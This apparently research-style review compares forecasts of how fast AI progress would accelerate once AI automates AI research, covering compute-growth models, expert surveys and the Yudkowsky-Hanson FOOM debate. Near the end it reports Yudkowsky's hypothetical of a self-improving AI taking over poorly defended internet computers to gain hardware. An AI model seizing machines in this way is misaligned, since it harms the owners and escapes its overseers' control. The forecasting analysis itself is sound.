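Davidson's 2023 report estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, and how much it would take for all of them. The simulation runs from the first level to the second. As AI takes over more of the software and chip research, effective compute grows faster. The median time between the two levels is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

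The time required depends heavily on how far apart the two levels are. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, and with no extra help from AI, a thousandfold gap would take three years to cross and a millionfold gap would take six. The 2.9-year estimate is also based on growing hardware.

The report's dates are now more outdated than its durations. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that by about 2040 AI would be able to do almost everything people can. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

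The main simulation stops at full automation. Davidson gave a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself after that point. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that in the median case where it did, effective compute would rise by another two to three orders of magnitude.

### Dividing human time by a speed-up

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied less on economics. They estimated how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next on fixed hardware, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

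They placed two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at everything, including choosing experiments, and runs as fast and in as many copies as the superhuman coder. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than a company's best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

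| Gap | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 times, rising to 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 times, rising to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 times, rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

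The speed-up rises during each gap, so the years of human work can't be divided by a single number. At a constant 25 times, 19 years of human work would take nine months, and at a constant 250 times it would take four weeks. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of human work completed, the gap takes 3.6 months, the 0.3 years in the table.

The 19 years come from a calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI will match a company's median researcher after the equivalent of ten years of research at the 2025 rate. People alone would then need five more years to reach the superhuman researcher, which raises the total effort by half. The next gap is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to rise by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. Uncertainty about the five-year figure leads to much greater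 uncertainty about the result. Replacing it with one year would give 2.3 years instead of 19, and replacing it with 25 would give almost 400.

The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The 80% interval for that delay runs from three months to more than 70 years. The long tail comes from simulations in which software progress nearly stops because nobody adds hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their upper figure for the last gap is probably too high.

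The interval may also not extend far enough at its fast end, because they varied the human times but gave each speed-up a single value. They used a speed-up of 25 for the superhuman researcher, which two survey-based methods supported. A third method multiplied separate guesses for each way such researchers could help and gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

The result depends most on how much research speeds up as AI researchers improve. In the median case, 50% more cumulative effort makes research five times faster, so r, the number of times the speed doubles with each doubling of cumulative effort, is about 4. If people needed ten years instead of five to reach the superhuman researcher, r would be 2.3. Closing the next gap would then take 60 years of human work, or about 11 months with AI's help.

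### A jump, a feedback loop and a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden return to the growth equation, assuming that hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research from the first day. They add a jump in speed when ASARA arrives and a limit on how good software can become. Each simulation samples values for four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
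| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response to more parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution, so every value in its range is equally likely. The other three inputs are log-uniform, so every doubling is equally likely. Doubling the AI workforce multiplies the speed of progress by 2<sup>p</sup>. The median p of 0.3 is a λ of 0.6 multiplied by 0.5, which assumes that labour accounts for half of progress and computing power for experiments the other half.

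#### The initial speed-up

By definition, ASARA multiplies research labour by 900, which is equivalent to having 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast. In the model, the extra researchers alone make progress only 2.8 times faster, because they duplicate work and still need experiments. Faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of 15 times. Three estimates of the total speedup based on surveys of AI researchers were 10, 21 and 28 times.

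Davidson and Houlden still centre their range on 8. They expect weaker AI systems to make many of the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives, which leaves less for ASARA to do.

#### The returns to research

The median r of 1.2 is the product of several adjustments to a measured value.

| Adjustment | Reason | r after it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Gains in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
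| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | AI also improves after the main training run | 4 |
| Take off a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Take off 0.5 | Researchers use up easy gains before about 2030 | 1.2 |

The result depends on the choice to include the doubling for capability. Without it, the median r would be 0.6, and the typical simulation would slow down from the start.

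The deduction for experiments is also much smaller than the one Ho and Whitfill considered, which cut r to a third of its value. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that companies have not become able to run more of these over time. Past progress therefore owed less to extra experiments than the growth in computing power suggests. With Ho and Whitfill's deduction, the median r would be about 0.5.

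#### The ceiling

Davidson and Houlden suppose that ASARA takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup>. Allowing for error, they put the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

They guess another 4 to 10 are possible beyond that. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than would be best for a language model of that size. People also spend most of their time learning things unrelated to AI research.

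The total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is far larger than any gain on record. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement in GPT-2's training efficiency over three years. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, limits further software gains to 10,000-fold by default, a limit that Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low.

In the plain growth equation, r never changes, so any value above 1 leads to a singularity. Davidson and Houlden instead subtract the same amount from r each time software doubles, and choose the amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. After half the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, r has fallen by half.

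A simulation that starts with r at 1.2 therefore stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, which is less than two orders of magnitude in the median case. One that starts at 3.6 accelerates for 72% of the distance. In every simulation, progress slows long before software gets close to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could fall much sooner than this, or not until the last order of magnitude.

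#### The probabilities

The results are in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. For scale, going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, and going from ChatGPT to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025, took another three.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

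Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most the first digit of these figures seriously. The range for the ceiling also limits how much progress is possible in the simulations. In two fifths of them, fewer than ten years of progress remain, however fast the research goes. Thirty years of progress in one year can't happen in any of them, and Davidson and Houlden think it would take a new paradigm that brings large gains without much more effective compute.

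They assume that software recently doubled every three months and accounted for half of all progress, so one year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. In a typical case, with all four inputs at the median, following their published steps gives about seven months for the first three years' worth of progress.

Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. At its fastest, software improves only about a third faster than on the day ASARA arrived. The first six years' worth of progress takes a little over two years, but the seventh takes almost four more, and the last few would take many thousands of years. The ceiling is therefore no use as an endpoint for measuring completion time, and a fixed amount of progress works better.

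The next table repeats this calculation with one input at a time moved to the end of its range. It gives the time needed for three years' worth of progress.

| Input changed | At its lowest | At its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 29 months | Under 2 months |
| Returns to research, r | More than 600 years | Under 3 months |
| Distance to the ceiling | 9 months | 7 months |
| Response to parallel labour, p | 8 months | 6 months |

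A low r can stop the process almost completely. Once r is high enough to avoid that, the initial speed-up matters more. The ceiling hardly affects the first three years' worth of progress, but it matters a great deal for ten years' worth.

All of these results assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is 1, which Davidson and Houlden call an important assumption. With σ well below 1, both the jump and the feedback would be weaker.

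In one variant of the model, training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, and the chance of three years' progress in one year stays at 57%. In a second variant, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, but much of the increase probably comes from other changes, since this variant also uses a higher r and starts three orders of magnitude further from the ceiling.

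### Research taste and growing hardware

The AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* calculation in December 2025. Its new model measures time from the arrival of an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and includes growth in the company's hardware. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of that point and 43% within three years, so the median is more than three years.

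Lifland himself expects somewhat faster progress, with probabilities of 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI might also automate chip research, chip production and much of the economy. Kokotajlo also moved some probability from the slow end of the distribution to the fast end.

The model gives most weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Once coding is automated, faster coding helps less and less because experiments are scarce, but better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment.

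Kokotajlo and Lifland's team therefore ask whether better taste could keep research accelerating after full automation, without further help from coding or new hardware. With the *AI 2027* model's median inputs, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

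Most of this change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. For *AI 2027*, the team inferred this rate from its guess about how long people would need to reach the superhuman researcher. The new estimate is based on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on various measures. This is better evidence, though nobody knows whether taste will follow the same pattern.

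In this model, the process continues even as doublings take longer, because new hardware and further gains in coding also contribute. The extra hardware shortens many of the runs that would have taken decades in the *AI 2027* model.

Simulations that start early also tend to finish fast, because some of the same inputs govern both. Of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link. He suspects that a late start could make the process extremely fast, because so much hardware would have accumulated by then.

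The starting date is very uncertain. One input determines whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's own model does not treat taste and engineering as separate skills, so METR uses it to predict only when automation arrives. In a later update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its model again and moved its timelines slightly earlier.

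### Two conditions for an explosion

Davidson and Houlden treat every improvement in AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Tadepalli holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

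Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit the speed of research. Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour would make research at most about six times faster than it would be with people alone. If AI could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370 times.

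Improving capability alone fails for a different reason, because it spreads the same chips over more tasks. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough hardware for the equivalent of 1,000 more. Even if AI learned to do every task, research effort could at most double unless the AI also became more efficient, so that the same hardware could do more work.

#### Testing the conditions

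Tadepalli tests each condition by comparing a growth rate with the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Their ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. The distribution of task lengths in METR's set implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

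This second ratio is based on little data. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times take longer than four hours, and the estimate of how much work each doubling automates depends on those 15. If the estimate includes all tasks longer than one hour, the share falls from 60% to about 30%.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published estimates. Both conditions hold in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects only the input ranges.

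The rate of efficiency progress may be the most useful input to measure next. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation ends in an explosion, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. No simulations explode in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

Published rates of efficiency progress range from 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest rate counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of hardware. With that rate alone, the efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. The highest rate comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. It is closer to the input the model requires, but covers only a few openly available AI systems over a short period.

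Tadepalli gives no completion time. In this model, an explosion means that growth accelerates indefinitely, though the acceleration can be very slow at first. With a ratio of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and it never reaches full automation, where Forethought's simulations begin.

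### Different questions and different answers

| Model | Start | Finish | Hardware | Result | Most influential assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | Grows | Median 2.9 years; 80% interval 0.8 to 12.5 years | The gap in effective compute between the two levels |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Fixed | Median about 1 year; 80% interval 3 months to over 70 years | How much better AI researchers speed up research |
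| Forethought | ASARA | 3 or 10 years' worth of progress | Fixed | 57% and 18% chance of fitting into one year | Returns to research and the initial speed-up |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Grows | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 years | How fast research taste improves |
| Tadepalli | Partly automated research | None | Fixed | Acceleration in 49% of simulations | The rate of efficiency progress |

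Some of these differences would remain even if all the modellers agreed about AI, because the estimates start from different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the automated coder is 26%. Starting from the superhuman coder, which is more advanced, the same model gives a 38% chance of reaching superintelligence at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median of about a year.

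Davidson's 80% interval ends at 12.5 years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's extends beyond 70, partly because the company in their model can't buy more chips when software progress stalls. A simulation with fixed hardware estimates only how long progress would take without more chips, so its slowest results are not predictions of what a real company would experience.

Other differences are real disagreements. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 50% chance, since it is their median. Both teams start from similar levels of AI and hold hardware fixed, so most of the gap must come from their assumptions about research.

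Much of the difference comes from r, which has a median of 4 in *AI 2027* and 1.2 in the Forethought model. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's factor of 2 for capability is too small, because a new method may achieve things that an old one could not with any amount of computing power. They compare this to chess, where the world's best player could not match the best programs even after billions of years of study. Davidson and Houlden base the factor of 2 on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

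The AI Futures Project's later model is closer to Forethought's, since neither has strong and lasting feedback from software in its median case. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent, because Lifland reviewed the Forethought paper and both teams used the same survey of five AI researchers to estimate how much abundant AI labour would speed up progress.

The estimates also differ widely because of the initial speed-up, which is the jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over the research. Forethought's median case has an eightfold jump, and software improves 512-fold in three months. Without the jump, that improvement would take two years. Chan and colleagues' calculation has no jump and gives 17 months for the same gain.

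## What durations do surveyed experts and forecasters give?

Asking people is a quicker way to get a probability for some duration. Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers and a few other academics to ask for theirs. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates Kruel's interviews from 2011 to 2013.

Kruel asked how likely it was that a human-level AI running at human speed, with a 100-gigabit internet connection, would "self-modify its way up to massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, within days, and in under five years. These are the answers of six people who gave numbers.

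| Respondent | Hours | Days | Under five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Abram Demski, if the AI gets more processing power | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| Abram Demski, if it doesn't | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Michael Littman | Near zero | Near zero | 1% |
| Tim Finin | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero | Zero |

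Others answered in words rather than numbers, and they disagreed just as much. Peter Bentley wrote that it won't happen, while Hector Levesque thought the chances were good. Kruel asked Jürgen Schmidhuber only about hours or days, but Schmidhuber called the probability high for the next few decades, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought it "could be very fast, could be impossible".

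Kruel later reworded the question, after several people objected that "human-level" intelligence was too vague to mean anything. The new version described an AI that started with professional competence in science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and no longer had an internet connection. The answers were no closer together. Richard Loosemore gave "near certainty", provided the AI wasn't built with "dumb techniques", and Monica Anderson gave 0.00%.

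### What they assumed about hardware

Demski gave two sets of answers that differ only in what he assumed about hardware. He thought of intelligence as a combination of processing power and knowledge. The internet connection would keep supplying knowledge, but the AI could not gain processing power by rewriting its own code. He thought that on fixed hardware it might become superhuman within five years, though not massively so. He put the chance of massive superhuman intelligence within five years at 90% if the AI could copy itself or acquire more machines.

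Kruel's question gave the AI's speed and its connection but not the amount of hardware. A 100-gigabit connection could send a 10-terabyte program to another data centre in about 13 minutes, but the copy would still need machines to run on. Respondents may therefore have assumed very different amounts of hardware, from a single computer to a large part of the internet.

J. Storrs Hall also argued from surplus hardware, saying that how long recursive self-improvement would take depended entirely on when it started. In 1970, all the computers in the world might just have been able to run one program equivalent to a person, and that program would have been far from able to improve itself to a superhuman level. He expected this to be trivial by 2050, because computing would be extremely cheap and the necessary algorithms would probably be freely available.

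### What they assumed about experiments

In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman's reason for doubt is the need for serial steps. He says that intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works, and that introspection cannot replace this. A model of the world can suggest solutions, he says, but is not good enough to evaluate them. He raised his answer from essentially zero to 1% for the five-year period because five years would at least leave time for some experiments.

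William Uther made a similar point about social skills. An AI would have to learn about people by dealing with them. It could talk to everyone on the planet at once, but some parts of learning about a system can't run in parallel. He also didn't see why an internet connection should help so much, since he'd had one for years and wasn't superhuman yet.

These objections are strongest for skills that depend on people or physical objects, and weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Paul Cohen thought no one was close to building a machine with human-level competence at general reasoning, but that once a machine could understand what it read, it would far outdo people within days, weeks or months.

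### How far is "vastly superhuman"?

Nilsson's probabilities are the highest in the table, but he may also have had the smallest gap between human-level and superhuman AI in mind. He measured superhuman intelligence by his "employment test", which concerns how many human jobs a machine can do. Earlier in the interview he had used the same test to date human-level AI, which he defined as doing around 80% of jobs at least as well as people. If he saw the two levels as close together, his 50% chance of getting from one to the other within days is a much weaker claim than it looks.

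The same problem appears within Eray Ozkural's reply. He expected that after five years a human-level AI would be 20 to 30 times faster than a human simply by running on newer computers, if hardware kept improving at its usual rate. But if "vastly" meant a thousand times faster, he put the probability at 10%.

Legg expected the people who had built a human-level system to scale it up to something significantly superhuman before it began to improve itself. If he was right, either some of the progress would come before the period Kruel asked about, or that period would include some ordinary human research.

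The time limits are also far apart. If "days" means up to a week, the next limit, five years, is 260 times longer. Demski put 85% of the probability between those two limits for an AI with more processing power, but the answers don't distinguish two weeks from four years. A low probability for five years could mean that the process takes six years, takes a century, or never happens. Hayes clearly meant never, since he thought nobody had demonstrated self-modification in any useful sense.

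### Less than thirty years

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out a more formal survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom posted the paper online in August 2025, but the answers are at least ten years old.

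"Less than 30 years" is only an upper limit, so people who expected the transition to take a week and people who expected it to take 25 years could both agree with it. Companies would also replace their computers several times in 30 years, so the figure does not describe a process on fixed hardware.

The gap between two median forecast dates, which people sometimes use to get a more precise duration, can differ from the median duration. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and superintelligence would follow in 2031, 2060 or 2051 respectively. The median dates are 2040 and 2051, which are 11 years apart, but the median duration is one year because the transition takes one year in two of the three cases. To find the median duration, researchers have to ask forecasters about the duration itself.

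### Small groups and large ones

The more recent groups that have considered fast transitions are small. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts. One topic was whether AI that could do AI research would lead to superintelligence within "months, days or even hours", often called a hard takeoff. Four of the experts thought this likely and one thought it unlikely. The four differed about how hard the takeoff would be, and the quoted range covers anything from a few hours to most of a year.

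METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, for predictions about the acceleration of AI progress under several hypothetical conditions. Stating the conditions gave everyone the same starting point, which Kruel's respondents lacked. But with only eight specialists, one person changing an answer from 0% to 100% would raise the specialists' average by 12.5 percentage points.

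AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly, got answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). If the respondents were a random sample and all answered a yes-or-no question, an even split would be accurate to within about two percentage points, compared with about 35 for a group of eight. The survey reused nearly all of its questions from 2016 and 2022 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so differences between the editions are unlikely to come from new wording.

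Respondents may also not be typical of their field. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to take part than others. Kruel could not make this check. He wrote to people who were well known, turned up in searches, or had been suggested by LessWrong readers, and many never replied. He published eleven refusals without names, including one from a researcher who thought such speculation was best left to science fiction writers. If sceptics were less willing to give a number, the published numbers are too high.

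### Wording and track records

Even a large and representative sample can give very different answers to slightly different questions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online critique, mentions a 2023 survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes, in which a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. No probability can exceed 100%, so the lower estimate must have been below about one in 750,000. Wording could not have moved Nilsson's 50% by anything like that factor, but its effect on small probabilities is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 0.01% and "near zero".

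The critique is mainly about how the institute reported the answers to one question. The institute had asked its panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as the probability of the scenario. The two can differ greatly, because a panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" may think there is no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

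Nobody can yet check a forecast of the completion time, but forecasters' results on other questions give some idea of how much to trust them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is weak evidence that such experts also overestimate durations, because someone can expect AI to reach a certain level later than it does and still be right about how long the next step takes.

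### What happens when opinions are averaged

Every answer in the table to Kruel's under-five-years question is either 90% or no more than 1%. Averaging the six people's probabilities, which is the usual way to combine them, gives about 30% if Demski's AI can get more processing power and about 15% if it can't, though none of the six believed either figure.

The same thing happens with whole distributions. Suppose one expert's median completion time is a month and another's is 30 years, and each gives an 80% interval from a quarter of the median to four times the median. If both distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, each has a single peak. Averaging them produces a distribution with two peaks, near a month and near 30 years, and only about 5% of the probability between six months and five years. The median of this averaged distribution is 19 months, although the first expert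 is more than 99% sure the process would take less time than that and the second is more than 99% sure it would take more.

If two experts' distributions are bell-shaped, with equal width and weight, their average has two peaks only if the medians are more than two standard deviations apart. With the intervals in this example, the medians have to differ by a factor of about nine. If each expert instead allowed for being wrong by a factor of 50 in either direction, the medians would have to differ by a factor of about 450. Distributions with medians of a month and 30 years, which differ by a factor of 360, would then merge into a single broad peak.

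A pooled distribution with two peaks may therefore mean only that the experts fall into two camps. It is no evidence that any one expert expects the process to be either very fast or very slow but not in between. If there are two camps, the relative height of the peaks depends on how many people from each camp the survey reached. Doubling the number of respondents who expect a fast process would make the early peak taller, even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

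Someone who trusts both camps equally has good reason to adopt the pooled distribution. Legg seems to have reached a similar view without averaging. He thought rapid self-improvement would be impossible if even the best possible algorithms gained very little intelligence from extra computing power, and he did not know whether that was the case.

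## Is the completion time likely to be bimodal?

Averaging opinions can produce two peaks, but a single forecaster could also expect them if the process tended to be either very fast or very slow. The best-known argument for this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "FOOM" was slang for an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

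### Yudkowsky's either-or argument

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares two bondholders. One holds a fixed amount of bonds and receives the same interest every year, while the other uses the interest to buy more bonds and gets exponential growth. He thought recursive self-improvement would change the curve even more than reinvestment does, because the AI's output goes back into what produces the improvements. He expected such a process to either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM".

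Anything between the two would require a coincidence in which further improvements got harder at almost exactly the rate at which the AI got better at finding them, through every change of method and hardware. Yudkowsky called the narrow range in which this happens the "soft takeoff keyhole", which is the region around r = 1 in the growth equation. LessWrong's summary of his companion post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the likelihood of anything like human-scale progress "unbelievably low".

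The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction comes from *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which Yudkowsky had posted eight days earlier. Fermi's team built the Chicago pile in layers, and Fermi calculated that the multiplication factor k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. One more layer was enough to change the outcome, because the reaction dies out at a k of 0.9994 and keeps growing at 1.0006. Yudkowsky called the analogy with AI "inexact", because a pile repeats the same reaction, whereas an AI has to find a new improvement each time.

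Yudkowsky came closest to describing a probability distribution in a comment under *Hard Takeoff*, where he wrote that from a human perspective an AI will be "so slow as to be bottlenecked, or so fast as to be FOOM". He compared the human timescale to livable temperatures, which are rare because most of the universe is far colder or far hotter than Earth.

The temperature comparison supports a weaker claim than bimodality. Suppose someone has no idea how long the process would take and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to a million years. Durations between six months and fifty years get only about 15% of the probability, because they cover two of the 13.5 orders of magnitude. This distribution is flat on that scale, so it has no peaks. Predicting two peaks requires a reason to think intermediate durations are less likely than both shorter and longer ones.

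Yudkowsky's argument also allows the AI to gain hardware. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind, which he counts as having flatlined. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents more machines. He suggests that 10,000 times the computing power might let it improve itself only ten times as fast (a λ of 0.25). That would still cut the fifty years to five, and each later improvement would have more hardware to work with. The same AI can therefore fall on the slow or fast side depending on whether it gets more hardware.

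His other main assumption was very fast serial thinking. He suspected that a well-designed AI on a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. Token counts for recent language models suggest a much smaller difference, roughly a factor of two. Salamon, who also expected sped-up AIs, did not predict two peaks. She thought the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was "comparatively small, although non-negligible", so she put most of her probability on a fast takeoff.

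### The replies

Hanson expected a gradual change, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises his view that people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and that each one becomes a starting point for others. Hanson described human history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. If so, feedback can produce steady growth for a long time, which Yudkowsky thought would need a coincidence. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed roughly the same throughout, so history contains no case in which the researchers themselves kept getting better.

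A commenter called Phil found a different weakness. Yudkowsky had written that he didn't believe any mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a hard takeoff. Phil replied that Yudkowsky then couldn't say a takeoff might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a target is without predicting the path of the asteroid that might hit it. This answer is fair in principle, but he didn't estimate the size of the keyhole. Phil also pointed out that the process would begin on a human timescale, because people would do most of the early work.

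The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which he imagines AI that raises economic growth to about 50% a year, followed by AI that raises it to 100%. He thinks the gap between them is probably "years rather than months or decades", which is in the middle of the range that Yudkowsky considered unlikely. However, Christiano is describing the whole economy, with its growing supply of chips, and he says there is rough agreement that progress will already be very fast by the time AI reaches human level.

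*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that most technologies improve through many small steps. Early guns, for example, took centuries to overtake crossbows. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a chain reaction doesn't occur at all until several breakthroughs come together. Anyone who expects AI to progress like nuclear weapons therefore needs independent evidence of a threshold below which AI systems make a few improvements to their successors and then stall. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, well before full automation, fits a gradual start better.

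If self-improvement starts gradually, the completion time would be longer measured from partial automation than from full automation. But this is no reason to expect the distribution of completion times from either starting point to have two peaks.

*Why AI may not foom* argues for ordinary exponential growth. Its example is an AI that equals the world's entire AI research community in 2080, after 80 years of research. Each year the AI adds one year's worth of research, an eightieth of what it started with, so its quality doubles about every 58 years. The post also assumes that twice the hardware makes the AI twice as fast, so a hundred times the hardware would cut the doubling time to about seven months. Exponential growth can therefore happen at any speed. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* similarly called the choice between fast and slow a false dichotomy, because the growth rate can take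 any value and no line separates the two.

### How narrow is the keyhole?

The chain reaction has a sharp threshold because it runs for many generations. At a k of 1.0006, neutron output takes about 1,155 generations to double. After ten generations, the outputs of a pile at 1.0006 and a pile at 0.9994 would differ by about 1%. After 10,000 generations, the first pile's output would have grown about 400-fold, and the second's would have fallen almost to zero. Recursive self-improvement might reach its goal in ten or twenty generations. If so, a value just above the threshold and one just below it would give similar results.

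The formula for a finite gain also shows that the sharp divide at r = 1 exists only if completion means an infinite gain. Suppose that software improves at Chan and colleagues' starting pace. If the feedback exponent ε is 0.01, the equation reaches infinity after 54 years, and if ε is −0.01, it never does. But a thousandfold gain takes 43 months in the first case and 46 months in the second.

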